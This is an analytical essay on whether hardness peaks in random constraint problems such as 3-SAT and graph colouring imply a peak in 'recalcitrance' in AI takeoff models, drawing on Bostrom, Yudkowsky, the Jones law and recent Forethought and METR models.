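# Non-monotone problem hardness and recalcitrance in AI takeoff models

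## Recalcitrance, constraint problems and the question that joins them

In AI forecasting, "takeoff" means the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, or the speed of that transition. The speed depends partly on how hard each further improvement is. Takeoff models usually assume that improvements get steadily harder along a smooth curve. Computer scientists have found a different pattern in constraint problems, such as timetabling and graph colouring. Random problems with few constraints are easy, those with an intermediate number are the hardest, and those with a great many are easy again. Whether this finding is a reason to change the assumption in takeoff models depends on what "hard" means in each field.

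### Takeoff and Bostrom's equation

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. He was writing about machines that did not exist yet, but the feedback loop he had in mind is now at least partly real. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from the observation that AI increasingly helps with AI research and development, and examines what could make capabilities escalate rapidly as a result.

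Bostrom's model of the process fits on one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort, human and machine, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Ben Hoffman describes recalcitrance as the marginal cost of intelligence in terms of work, and notes that this cost may vary during the process.

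Made-up numbers can illustrate the equation. Suppose a system has 100 units of intelligence and each further unit takes 10 units of effort. The system supplies all the effort itself, at one unit a month per unit of intelligence. It gains 100/10 = 10 units in the first month and 110/10 = 11 in the second, so its intelligence goes from 100 to 110, 121 and then 133.1. This growth is exponential, with a doubling about every seven months, even though recalcitrance stays constant. If the effort required per unit instead rises in proportion to intelligence, to 11 at level 110 and 12 at level 120, the system gains 10 units every month and its growth is linear.

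The equation does not require recalcitrance to stay constant or rise. Bostrom gives different profiles to different routes to greater intelligence. Better diet and public health have steeply diminishing returns. Recalcitrance for human genetic enhancement is U-shaped, falling as the methods improve and rising later as returns decline. A U shape has a trough rather than a peak, so this is not a precedent for recalcitrance that peaks, but it does show that Bostrom did not commit himself to a steady rise.

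Recalcitrance also enters Bostrom's case for a fairly fast takeoff at two points. *Superintelligence 6*, which does not accept the case, breaks it into ten steps. One is that recalcitrance will probably drop or hold steady when AI reaches human level. Another is that it will not grow much between superintelligence and the "crossover", the point past which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. A peak in recalcitrance, meaning a stretch where improvement is harder than it is before or after, would weaken whichever of these steps covers that stretch.

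Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities in the equation, so it should not be treated as physics. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to a critic, stresses that Bostrom meant his equations "for illustration only" and regards one-dimensional intelligence as a simplification. The forum post *What is optimization power, formally?* is harsher, arguing that Bostrom defines optimization power only through recalcitrance and the rate of change, which makes the definition circular.

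That complaint is fair, but recalcitrance can still be measured in practice. Researchers can measure effort independently, in researcher-hours or computing time, and then choose a scale for counting improvements in capability. One such scale is compute efficiency (how little computation a given performance takes), and another is time horizon (how long a task, in human working time, the system can finish). Recalcitrance is then the ratio of measured effort to measured improvement. However, the shape of the curve depends on the scale. If effort per unit of improvement has a hump on one scale, a second scale that divides the hardest stretch into more units will flatten or remove the hump. Anyone who predicts a peak in recalcitrance therefore has to say on which scale.

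### Constraint problems and search cost

A constraint problem asks for values for a set of variables such that every stated condition holds. The standard test case is satisfiability, or SAT, in which every variable is either true or false. In 3-SAT each condition offers three alternatives, each about a different variable, and it holds if at least one of the alternatives does. Here is a small instance (one particular problem) with three variables, A, B and C:

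1. A is true, or B is true, or C is true.
2. A is true, or B is true, or C is false.
3. A is true, or B is false, or C is true.
4. A is true, or B is false, or C is false.
5. A is false, or B is true, or C is true.

If we first guess that A is false, conditions 1 to 4 must hold through B and C alone. If B is also false, condition 1 requires C to be true and condition 2 requires it to be false. If B is true, conditions 3 and 4 conflict over C in the same way. So A cannot be false, and we have to go back and make it true. That satisfies conditions 1 to 4, and making B true satisfies condition 5 whatever C is.

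This search took five guesses: A false, B false, B true, A true, B true. Starting with A true would have taken two. Search cost, the number of steps a given algorithm needs on an instance, therefore depends on the algorithm as well as on the problem. Mammen and Hogg, in *A New Look at the Easy-Hard-Easy Pattern of Combinatorial Search Difficulty*, count the nodes (roughly, the guesses) explored by programs that guess and back up much like the procedure above. Singer, Gent and Smaill, in *Backbone Fragility and the Local Search Cost Peak*, count flips in local search, which starts by giving every variable a random value and then flips one value at a time.

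Any method will work on a problem with three binary variables, because there are only eight combinations to try. With 100 variables there are about 10^30, and it matters a great deal which kind of difficulty one means.

Worst-case difficulty concerns the hardest instances of each size. 3-SAT is hard by that standard because it is NP-hard, which means a quick method for solving every instance would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. But a worst-case result does not establish how hard a particular instance is. Typical difficulty is the median or average search effort over instances generated by a stated procedure. To generate a random 3-SAT instance, one fixes the number of variables, draws three of them at random for each condition, and tosses a fair coin for each variable drawn to decide whether it appears as "true" or "false".

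The recipe has one adjustable parameter, the constraint density, which is the number of conditions divided by the number of variables (5/3 in the example above). NP-hardness is a property of 3-SAT as a whole, so it does not change with density. But typical search time rises and then falls as density increases, a pattern known as the hardness peak. The peak lies near the satisfiability threshold, the density of about 4.27 at which large random instances switch from almost always solvable to almost never solvable. An argument that AI research will run into NP-hard problems therefore cannot establish a hardness peak, because a peak requires a recipe for generating problems and a parameter that varies.

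### What "easy again" means

The hardness peak comes from comparing different problems. It does not describe one solver's progress, although people who hear that problems get hard and then easy again tend to picture someone working through a difficult middle and reaching an easier end.

In the three-variable example, each condition rules out exactly one of the eight combinations, so five conditions leave three solutions and all eight possible conditions leave none. Large random problems behave in much the same way as density rises. In Mammen and Hogg's experiments, the share of solvable problems falls from one to zero across the region where the hard problems cluster. The easy problems at densities above that region are therefore almost all unsolvable. They are easy because so many conditions apply that a backtracking program hits a contradiction after a few guesses and can abandon whole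 branches early. The program finishes quickly by showing that no solution exists.

Mammen and Hogg looked at solvable problems alone and found that these, too, were hardest at an intermediate level of constraint and easier beyond it. Singer and colleagues describe the same pattern for local search, and report that it surprised several researchers because solutions keep getting scarcer past the threshold. Quick proofs of impossibility therefore cannot fully explain why heavily constrained problems are easier. Still, solvable problems become very rare past the threshold, and each is a separate problem with its own conditions. Finding that a heavily constrained solvable problem takes less work than a moderately constrained one is a comparison between two problems, and doesn't show how the work on either one progressed.

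Heavily constrained problems are also easy only for some solvers. Local search usually cannot prove that a problem has no solution. A typical heavily constrained instance has none, so local search would keep flipping values until it was stopped. Singer and colleagues had to filter out the unsolvable instances with a different kind of program before they could measure local search's performance.

Bostrom's jigsaw puzzle is a defensible version of the idea that a problem can have a difficult middle and an easy finish. The corners and edges go in easily, the next pieces are harder to place, and towards the end the work speeds up because fewer possibilities remain. This is a single puzzle whose conditions stay the same throughout, and it gets easier because it is nearly complete. The worked example was a little like this. Most of the work went into finding that A could not be false, and two guesses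 then finished the search. We cannot test this idea with a curve of search cost against constraint density, because every point on the curve is the total cost of a finished search. We would need to observe individual searches as they run.

This difference matters a great deal for takeoff. If AI research resembles the jigsaw, developers might struggle through a hard patch and then speed up. If it resembles random 3-SAT past its hardness peak, developers would discover quickly and with little effort that no design meets all their requirements. Recalcitrance would then be infinite, even though the search was easy, because no amount of effort would produce the next unit of improvement.

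### The argument from constraint problems to takeoff

To get from random constraint problems to a peak in recalcitrance, one needs something like the following:

1. Improving an AI system is a search under constraints: developers, human or machine, look for a design that satisfies many conditions at once.
2. Some quantity acts as the constraint density of that search.
3. Progress moves that quantity through a critical value.
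4. The methods that developers use suffer a peak in search cost around that value.
5. Therefore recalcitrance rises and then falls as AI improves.

Most people will readily grant the first premise, partly because it is so weak. It would be true of almost any engineering project. The second is much stronger, because it requires both a quantity that somebody could in principle measure and something to serve as the random recipe. The third and fourth are empirical claims about AI research.

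Even with all four, the conclusion does not quite follow. Search cost is the total cost of processing one instance, while recalcitrance is the cost of one unit of improvement on a capability scale. Inferring recalcitrance from search cost would require each unit of improvement to correspond to solving one instance, or some steady number of them, and the searches to succeed. A search that quickly proves there is no solution counts as easy but produces no improvement.

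Nobody seems to have published this argument. Several writers have come close to parts of it.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) explicitly links search to recalcitrance. Benthall finds that if recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence while the system uses its intelligence to improve itself, growth settles at a constant speed, as in the straight-line example above. He expects recalcitrance to rise because a system finds the easiest improvements first and then has to search harder and harder for more. (He also writes that Bostrom does not mention that recalcitrance might rise, which is unfair, since Bostrom describes diminishing returns on several routes.) But in his account the search effort only increases, with no density or threshold and nothing that would reduce it again.

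*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) also describes a critical point, which a reader could confuse with the one in the constraint argument. It is the point where the boost that better AI gives to further research just balances the rate at which research gets harder, so it depends on the strength of a feedback loop, not on constraint density. In Burtsev's basic model, difficulty rises smoothly towards the limit of what the current research paradigm can reach, and drops if a breakthrough raises that limit. With his illustrative settings, and leaving aside any help from AI, research that has come 80 per cent of the way to the limit is 4 per cent as productive as it was at the start. By the same formula, a breakthrough that doubled the limit would raise this to 36 per cent. Improvement can therefore get harder and then easier, but because of a new paradigm, which could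 arrive at any level of capability. The constraint argument would tie the peak in difficulty to a particular constraint density.

The remaining near misses are forum discussions. *What is optimization power, formally?* calls it odd that talk of optimization power ignores computational complexity theory. A commenter suggests borrowing from combinatorial optimization theory, which covers these search problems, but nobody in the thread goes on to discuss a hardness peak. In the reading group on Bostrom's book, one commenter argued against a fast takeoff because many of the problems a superintelligence would want to solve, such as large-scale scheduling, are computationally hard. This argument relies on worst-case difficulty, and the same commenter conceded that general-purpose solvers for SAT and related problems had recently had a lot of practical success, but was unsure how far this weakened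 the point.

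## How takeoff models represent rising difficulty

A recalcitrance curve gives the cost of the next unit of improvement at every level of capability. Calling such a curve "smooth" can mean any of three things:

- **No jumps:** a slightly more capable system costs only slightly more, or slightly less, to improve.
- **Always rising:** a more capable system never costs less to improve than a less capable one.
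- **Constant exponent:** every doubling of capability multiplies the cost by the same factor.

If the effort needed for an improvement is 10, 20, 40 and 80 at capability levels 1, 2, 4 and 8, it can follow a curve that always rises, has a constant exponent and has no jumps. Values of 10, 15, 60 and 900 also rise throughout, but the factor per doubling of capability keeps growing, so no constant exponent fits them. Values of 10, 30, 30 and 10 can lie on a curve with no jumps, but that curve rises to a peak and then falls.

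If difficulty peaks and then falls, it is not always rising, so a model with a constant exponent above zero cannot represent it. The rise and fall can still be gradual, which means a peak could exist even if AI progress is steady. Sudden breakthroughs do not establish that there is a peak.

### Uneven difficulty in Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Bostrom wrote that the shape of the recalcitrance curve around human level was "not yet well characterized". He described how people usually make the easiest improvements first, which makes later ones harder, but also how some improvements make further ones easier and can set off a cascade.

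Bostrom's survey of routes to greater intelligence includes nearly every shape of recalcitrance curve. Smart drugs may get easier to improve before they get harder, because pharmacologists still lack basic knowledge that they could acquire. Brain implants start with very high recalcitrance, which might plummet if surgeons ever achieved full integration with the cortex. Organisations are hard to improve at any point. People put vast effort into improving them, yet humanity's total capacity grows by perhaps a couple of per cent a year.

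For whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular brain on a computer, Bostrom expects recalcitrance to fall and then possibly rise. The first emulation requires difficult and perhaps expensive scanning. Once it runs, improving it is mostly a software problem, and programmers can make easy gains until they have removed the worst inefficiencies. Politics could then push recalcitrance either way, for instance through limits on copying emulations.

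For other kinds of AI, his most striking case is a single missing insight. Programmers might be stuck below human level for a long time because they lack one idea, and the system might leap far past human level once somebody has it. If the earlier progress had been easy, this would be a true peak in recalcitrance, with one very hard step between two easy stretches. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion replied that this seems to happen rarely on a large scale, and that one could make the same argument about any project. That seems right. The case shows that a peak is possible but gives no reason to expect one. The peak would also come from a missing idea, which need not be related to how many conditions a design must meet.

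In another of his examples, apparent recalcitrance depends on how one measures it. Suppose an AI has a special-purpose part and a general-purpose part, and performs as well as the better of the two. The special-purpose part scores 50. The general-purpose part starts at 20 and gains 5 points for every month of work. The system's score stays at 50 for six months, making recalcitrance look infinite, and then rises by 5 points a month, even though the general-purpose part is equally easy to improve throughout.

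Bostrom also thought that a human-level system might improve with little effort by reading, since a machine with a ten-year-old's comprehension and a computer's speed could master the Library of Congress within weeks. A commenter asked why such a machine would not have read most of the internet on its way to human level. The commenter turned out to be right, because developers train language models on vast amounts of internet text from the start.

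When Bostrom modeled recalcitrance as changing, he had it fall as capability rose. He supposed that capability doubles every 18 months under constant outside effort, so the effort needed for one more unit of capability is inversely proportional to the level already reached. If this pattern continued past the crossover, where the system's own work matches everyone else's, the next doubling would take 7.5 months and a thousandfold gain would take 17.9 months. He meant this as an illustration and expected physical limits to end the pattern.

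In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks how much extra cognitive work an AI gets back when it invests cognitive work in improving itself. He compares this return to k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a nuclear pile. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is slightly above 1, the reaction grows at a manageable pace, and if k is far above 1, it grows explosively.

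In the argument for a fizzle, as Yudkowsky presents it, most search spaces are exponentially large, so work w yields an improvement of only log(w), and reinvesting the gain barely helps. With w = 100 and natural logarithms, the first return is 4.605. Adding that to the original work raises the return to 4.650, and another round raises it to 4.651. Like the argument from constraint problems, this one treats AI research as a search, but here the difficulty only rises.

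Yudkowsky rejects the fizzle, mainly because natural selection did not need ten times as long for each successive improvement in hominid brains. Evolution went from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* much faster than it had reached *Homo erectus*, so he would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. He also sees no reason for difficulty to start rising sharply just past human level.

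He objects to specific irregularities that nobody has observed, but he accepts that the relations between difficulty for evolution and difficulty for engineers "are bound to be irregular somewhere". Similarly, a peak in recalcitrance somewhere is much easier to believe in than a peak at a particular point, such as human level. Forecasters need to know where the peak is, because a peak that AI passed years ago has no effect on a future takeoff.

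Yudkowsky discusses two other kinds of unevenness that one could confuse with a peak. The first is a one-time gain. Humans may owe much of their advantage over chimpanzees to language, which lets knowledge accumulate across people and generations. If that was a threshold, nobody can collect the same gain by crossing it again, and a curve fitted through it would make later progress look too cheap. (He also considers the reply that humans may be only 1 per cent of the way over the threshold, since AIs could copy whole skills from one another.)

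The second is his "bottleneck or breakthrough" claim that a self-improving mind either gets stuck or breaks through into fast growth, with few minds in between. A mind may get stuck without reaching a peak in difficulty, because it is too weak to find improvements even where difficulty rises at an ordinary rate. In Bostrom's terms, such a mind has low optimization power, and outside help could get it improving.

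Difficulty also depends on the searcher. Evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only a few times, because the intermediate forms are useless to an animal, whereas an engineer can picture the finished wheel and build it. The amount of search a constraint problem requires likewise depends on the algorithm. An obstacle for human researchers might not be one for the AI systems that replace them. Yudkowsky expects a rational agent to look for ways around obstacles.

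### The Jones law

Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky, then, is the source of the assumption that difficulty rises along a smooth curve. It belongs mainly to later quantitative models, whose builders needed a formula that they could fit to data. They took one from the economics of growth, where it goes by the name of the Jones law, after the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

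Here A is the level of software, for instance its compute efficiency, and E is the research effort per year. The other three symbols are constants. The growth rate is the percentage improvement per year.

The formula follows from two rules. First, multiplying research effort E by a given factor always has the same proportional effect on the growth rate of software, whatever the starting level of E. Doubling E multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, where λ is usually below 1 because researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's work. Second, the same holds for the level of software A, except that each doubling divides the growth rate by 2^β because the remaining improvements are harder to find. Among continuous functions, only powers behave this way at every scale, so the growth rate must be a constant times E^λ times A^(−β).

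If E^λ is the optimization power and progress means proportional growth, the Jones law implies a recalcitrance of A^β / θ in Bostrom's equation, a power law that rises whenever β is above zero. Software that is sixteen times better is then twice as hard to improve by a further 1 per cent if β = 0.25, and sixteen times as hard if β = 1. The Jones law thus builds in the assumption that recalcitrance rises steadily, without jumps and with a constant exponent.

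The rise depends on measuring improvement in percentages. In absolute units of A, recalcitrance is A^(β−1) / θ, which falls as A grows if β is below 1. With β = 0.25, the sixteenfold improvement that doubled the effort needed for a 1 per cent gain cuts the effort needed for one absolute unit to an eighth.

We can now derive the returns to research, r. Suppose effort grows exponentially. For software to grow at a steady rate, the boost from extra effort must exactly offset the rising difficulty. One doubling of effort multiplies the speed by 2^λ, and each doubling of software divides it by 2^β, so the two balance when software doubles λ/β times for every doubling of effort. If software lags behind this ratio, growth speeds up until it has caught up, and if software runs ahead, growth slows. Cumulative effort eventually doubles as often as yearly effort does, so this ratio is the r defined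 by cumulative effort:

r = λ / β

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, r is 1.2.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that effort E is proportional to A because better software means more or better AI researchers. Replacing E with A in the Jones law makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1. Recalcitrance then rises throughout, but optimization power rises faster.

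### Falling returns and a ceiling

A constant exponent cannot be right forever, because if r stays above 1, the formula implies that software becomes infinitely good in a finite time. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, attempts to model what happens before and after returns decline.

The simulation starts when a company has automated its AI research completely. For concreteness, each human researcher gives way to 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much cognitive labour. The amount of computing power stays fixed. Research needs both labour and computing power for experiments, so Forethought combines them into one research input:

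research input = labour^α × compute^(1−α)

Labour grows in proportion to software, while compute does not grow at all. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λα−β), where S is the level of software. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the last one. Because only the labour part of the input grows, the relevant returns are r = λα/β rather than λ/β. Writing p for λα, one can express the same rule as

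next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Forethought's median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so that p is 0.3 and r is 1.2. Software had recently doubled about every three months, on Forethought's estimate, and automation makes progress eight times as fast at the median. The first doubling therefore takes about 11 days, and the second takes 3.4 per cent less time than the first. (The eightfold speed-up is a sudden jump, but in optimization power, not in recalcitrance.)

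The ceiling comes in through r. After every doubling of software, Forethought subtracts a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that the ceiling is 60 doublings away. Then r starts at 1.2 and loses 0.02 per doubling:

| Doublings completed | r | Length of next doubling relative to the last | Implied difficulty exponent β |
|---|---|---|---|
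| 0 | 1.2 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 1.15 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 0.3 | 1.62 | 1.00 |
| 59 | 0.02 | about 27,000 | 15 |

Progress accelerates for only the first sixth of the distance to the ceiling. The values in the last column are calculated by holding p fixed, which makes β equal to p/r. Forethought's model therefore drops the constant exponent, but it still has no jumps, and recalcitrance still always rises.

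The formula also cannot represent a peak in recalcitrance, so simulating one requires changing the formula rather than its inputs. Each doubling of software multiplies recalcitrance by 2^β, so recalcitrance falls only if β is negative. But β is p/r, which is positive for any positive r. Forethought draws its starting r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Research gets harder at every value in that range, though very slowly at the high end.

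Forethought ran the simulation many times with random draws for the starting speed-up, r, p and the distance to the ceiling. It found about a 60 per cent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. The chances of compressing the same amounts into four months were about 40 and 10 per cent. Allowing for the time to retrain each new system hardly changed these figures. The chance of compressing more than ten years into one rose to 32 per cent in a variant where AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, r starts higher and the ceiling is further away.

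Forethought doesn't claim that the model's exact numbers are reliable, and the first limitation it lists is the assumption of smooth trends. The simulation leaves out the possibilities that superhuman AI finds a radically new paradigm and that the current paradigm stops yielding progress soon after research is automated. Forethought concludes that the model underestimates extreme outcomes in both directions. A peak in recalcitrance would be a mixture of the two, with progress almost stopping and later recovering.

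The assumption that r declines evenly is also a guess. According to Forethought, returns might worsen while software is still far below its limit, perhaps because large gains need huge experiments that nobody has the computing power to run. Or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of that limit.

### Research taste and low-hanging apples

Forethought describes software with one number and asks how fast it doubles. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) has three stages. The first ends when AI can do all of a company's coding. In the second, AI catches up with the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The third goes from fully automated research to superintelligence and then to the limits of intelligence.

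Taste matters so much because once AI writes all the code, more coding ability adds less and less, and the computing power available for experiments limits progress. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. In the fastest takeoffs, improvements in taste are enough to make each doubling of capability quicker than the last, even without extra computing power. This is known in the model as a taste-only singularity. Whether it happens depends on how quickly taste improves and how quickly ideas become harder to find.

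A simplified version, which does not use the model's own equations, shows the link to the Jones law. If the number of experiments stays fixed and the value of each experiment grows as A^m, where m measures how strongly taste improves with software, then effective research effort is proportional to A^m and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λm−β). Progress accelerates if λm exceeds β. The difficulty exponent β has the same role as before, but it is now offset by improving taste instead of a growing number of AI researchers.

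In simulations, the results range from a takeoff lasting months to an explosion that stalls until more computing power arrives. Using his own parameters, one of the model's builders got a 26 per cent chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 per cent chance within three years. He then raised these to 30 and 60 per cent to allow for factors outside the model, such as the automation of chip production. He does not list uncertainty about a peak in difficulty among his reasons.

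Most takeoff models represent the state of the research with a single number, such as the efficiency of the best algorithm. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that two research programmes with the same number can have very different prospects.

Their picture is an apple tree. Each apple is a possible improvement. A human can reach every apple, though slowly. An AI agent picks faster but reaches only the lower branches. If h is the share of apples within the agent's reach, then

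share of apples left = h × e^(−bH − aM) + (1 − h) × e^(−bH)

where H and M are the amounts spent on human and machine picking, and b and a are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones.

Two trees each have 50 low apples and 50 high ones. Humans pick half of each kind from the first tree, leaving 25 low and 25 high. Agents, which can reach only the low apples, pick all 50 of them from the second tree. Both trees have lost 50 apples, so a model that tracks progress with a single number treats them as identical. But further work by agents would yield up to 25 more apples from the first tree and none from the second. Recalcitrance for agents is therefore modest at the first tree and infinite at the second, even though progress is the same.

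At a given level of capability, A, recalcitrance can still vary with how the developers reached that level and who does the next piece of work. The usual takeoff models cannot represent this, because their difficulty term depends only on A.

The apple-tree model also produces modest peaks in cost. Each further apple costs more as agents strip the lower branches, until a better agent with a longer reach arrives and the cost drops. Cunningham and Shetty compare this pattern to punctuated equilibrium, the idea that evolution alternates between long quiet periods and short bursts of change. As long as humans remain involved in the research, they limit the height of the peaks, because a sensible developer switches back to human researchers once they offer more improvement per dollar. Cunningham and Shetty still expect total progress to look smooth, since companies release new models often and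 human discoveries open up new work for agents.

Cunningham and Shetty draw their evidence mostly from optimization projects. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. One human invention, a training method called Muon, saved 21 per cent by itself, while two of the records that AI systems helped to set saved roughly 1 per cent each. Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one place that an agent's contribution, as of March 2026, is worth about a week of professional work, and in another place about a month. They stress that a second run would not add the same amount again. Figures like these date quickly because each new model can do more, but the structural point about the two trees does not depend on them.

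The more general version of the model allows any distribution of apples over heights, including a stretch with hardly any. When AI works on AI research, each harvest determines how far the next agent can reach, so a sparse stretch could slow or stop the process even if there were plenty of apples above it. This is the closest these models come to a peak in difficulty at a particular level of capability. However, the model gives no reason to expect such a stretch and doesn't specify where one would be. Cunningham and Shetty call the self-improving version a proof of concept.

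### What a hard limit implies

Benthall gives a more theoretical reason for recalcitrance to rise. He treats prediction as an essential part of intelligence and lists four ways a system could get better at it: calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from a better prior (the beliefs it holds before it sees any data), or obtaining better data.

Accuracy has a hard limit because no system can do better than a perfect calculation, and the hardware sets a hard limit on speed. Recalcitrance becomes infinite at both limits. Benthall considers the recalcitrance of the prior infinite everywhere, because the prior is by definition what the system did not learn, so the system has no intelligent way to change it. He leaves the recalcitrance of data as unknown because collecting data depends on the outside world. He concludes that a system cannot get very far by modifying itself alone,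 although he concedes that this is "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

A limit on intelligence fixes only the far end of the recalcitrance curve. Suppose recalcitrance is proportional to 1/(1 − I/L), where I is intelligence and L is the limit, and L is a million times human level. Recalcitrance becomes infinite at L, but at a thousand times human level it is only 0.1 per cent higher than at human level. Other curves with the same limit fall before they rise, or have a local peak halfway. To learn anything about the human range, we would need to know how far away the limit is and how early it begins to raise recalcitrance noticeably.

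Forethought roughly estimates that the ceiling on training efficiency is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. Matching the efficiency of human learning would account for 2 to 6 of those, and going beyond it would add another 4 to 10, for example through better data and fewer physical constraints than a brain has. Forethought admits that much of this is guesswork. But if the estimate is anywhere near right, we can infer very little about the first few orders of magnitude from the ceiling alone. In Forethought's model, the ceiling affects returns from the start only because Forethought assumes that r declines evenly.

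Benthall's treatment of priors is also less restrictive than it looks, because a system that has learned a lot from data can design a successor with better built-in assumptions. He could fairly reply that this is a use of data, but data is the one factor whose recalcitrance he leaves open.

### Why a peak needs an independent scale

Several of these curves change shape with the unit of measurement. Bostrom's falling curve is flat if we count doublings instead of absolute units, since his system doubles at regular intervals under constant effort. Under the Jones law with β = 0.25, difficulty rises for percentage gains and falls for absolute ones. This problem is general, and a short proof shows how serious it is.

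Start from Bostrom's equation, with recalcitrance as some function R of intelligence I:

dI/dt = O / R(I)

R can have any shape, including a tall peak, as long as it is always positive and finite. Now define a new scale J, which adds up recalcitrance from some starting level to the present one:

J = ∫ R(I) dI

J always increases with I, so the two scales rank all systems in the same order. By the chain rule, the speed of progress on the new scale is

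dJ/dt = R(I) × dI/dt = R(I) × O / R(I) = O

Recalcitrance on the J scale is therefore 1 everywhere, and the peak has gone.

J is the total optimization power that has gone into a system. Suppose that five successive units of intelligence require 10, 20, 60, 20 and 10 units of optimization power. As the system gains them, J rises from 0 to 10, 30, 90, 110 and 120. The third unit of intelligence, which is the hardest to gain, becomes 60 units on the J scale, each requiring one unit of optimization power, as every unit of J does by definition.

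Rescaling capability can also turn constant recalcitrance into a curve with one peak, two peaks or any other positive shape. The claims that recalcitrance has a peak or that it always rises are therefore meaningful only if something other than effort fixes the capability scale.

The arrival dates of two particular systems, such as the first to automate coding and the first to automate all AI research, are the same on any scale, and so is the total effort needed to get from one to the other. Infinite recalcitrance also survives a change of scale, because rescaling can't let a system pass a point that no amount of effort can reach. But whether progress is harder at one point than before and after depends on the scale, because that comparison is of effort per unit on the scale.

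The same research can look increasingly hard when progress is measured by compute efficiency, yet increasingly easy when it is measured by time horizon. In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, ideas become harder to find as software improves. But the model also predicts that successive doublings of time horizon will eventually get easier, because an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite time horizon.

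Estimates of r also depend heavily on the unit used to measure software. Forethought starts with an estimate of 1.4 for training efficiency, then converts it to a scale on which software doubles when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. It assumes that one doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of copies, which raises r to 2.8 before any other adjustment. The conversion makes sense because the rule that progress accelerates when r exceeds 1 assumes that research labour is proportional to the level of software, and measuring software in equivalent copies makes that true. On a different scale, the threshold would be different.

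Hardness peaks in constraint problems are more robust than peaks in recalcitrance, because search effort is a total rather than an amount per unit. Stretching or squeezing parts of the density axis can move a hardness peak or change its width, without changing its height or removing it. Recalcitrance is the effort needed per unit of intelligence gained, so rescaling the intelligence axis can change the height of a peak or remove it entirely.

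## The hardness peak in random constraint problems

Graph colouring means giving every node in a network one of k colours so that no two linked nodes match. The problem is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) for three or more colours. Yet by the end of the 1980s researchers had reported that a simple program could colour almost any random graph with little backtracking. *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, 1991) explained that the hard instances cluster around a critical value of some parameter, such as the average number of links per node, and that earlier experiments had mostly sampled other values.

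### The first experiments

Cheeseman and colleagues tested four kinds of problem. One was to find a Hamilton circuit, a closed route through a network that visits every node exactly once. They varied the average number of links per node, generated 20 random graphs at each value, and ran a backtracking program that tried the best-connected nodes first. In theory, circuits go from almost always absent to almost always present at about ln N + ln ln N links per node, where N is the number of nodes. For 100 nodes that is 6.1 links. Search effort peaked at this transition, but the results understate the peak because the program gave up on the hardest graphs at a preset limit, and those graphs were counted in the averages as if it had finished them there.

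For graph colouring with k colours, the researchers first simplified each graph by removing nodes with fewer than k neighbours, since such a node can always take a colour its neighbours don't use. Each removal can leave other nodes with fewer than k neighbours, and all the "hard" graphs the team had built by hand became trivial. Among the random graphs that survived simplification, the computation needed for 3-colouring peaked at about 5.4 links per node, where the graphs stopped having valid colourings. Satisfiability problems showed a similar peak.

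The fourth problem was the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the cheapest route through a set of cities. A cheapest route always exists, so there is no switch from solvable to unsolvable. The team kept the average cost of a link at 10 and varied how widely the costs were spread. If all links cost nearly the same, many routes tie for cheapest and one is easy to find. If costs vary enormously, only the cheap links matter. The search was hardest in between, where it could waste time on many different routes that were almost as good as the best one.

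Cheeseman and colleagues conjectured that every NP-complete problem has such a critical value, and that problems with quick general methods have no transition, or have one only at small sizes. 2-SAT, where each condition offers two alternatives instead of three, is a counterexample to the second claim. A computer can solve any 2-SAT instance quickly, yet large random instances switch from almost always solvable to almost never solvable at a density of 1. A sharp threshold therefore does not guarantee a hardness peak. The evidence for the first claim was weak. The team estimated the chance that a graph was colourable from about five graphs per setting, and had no estimates in the transition region because the computations there took too long.

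Random 3-SAT became the standard test after Mitchell, Selman and Levesque showed in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (1992) that random formulas, which often seem surprisingly easy, are hard when generated in the right way with the right parameter values. They varied the constraint density and ran a simple form of the Davis–Putnam procedure. If a condition has only one alternative left, the program makes that alternative true. If a variable appears only as "true" or only as "false" in the remaining conditions, the program sets it accordingly. It guesses only when neither rule applies.

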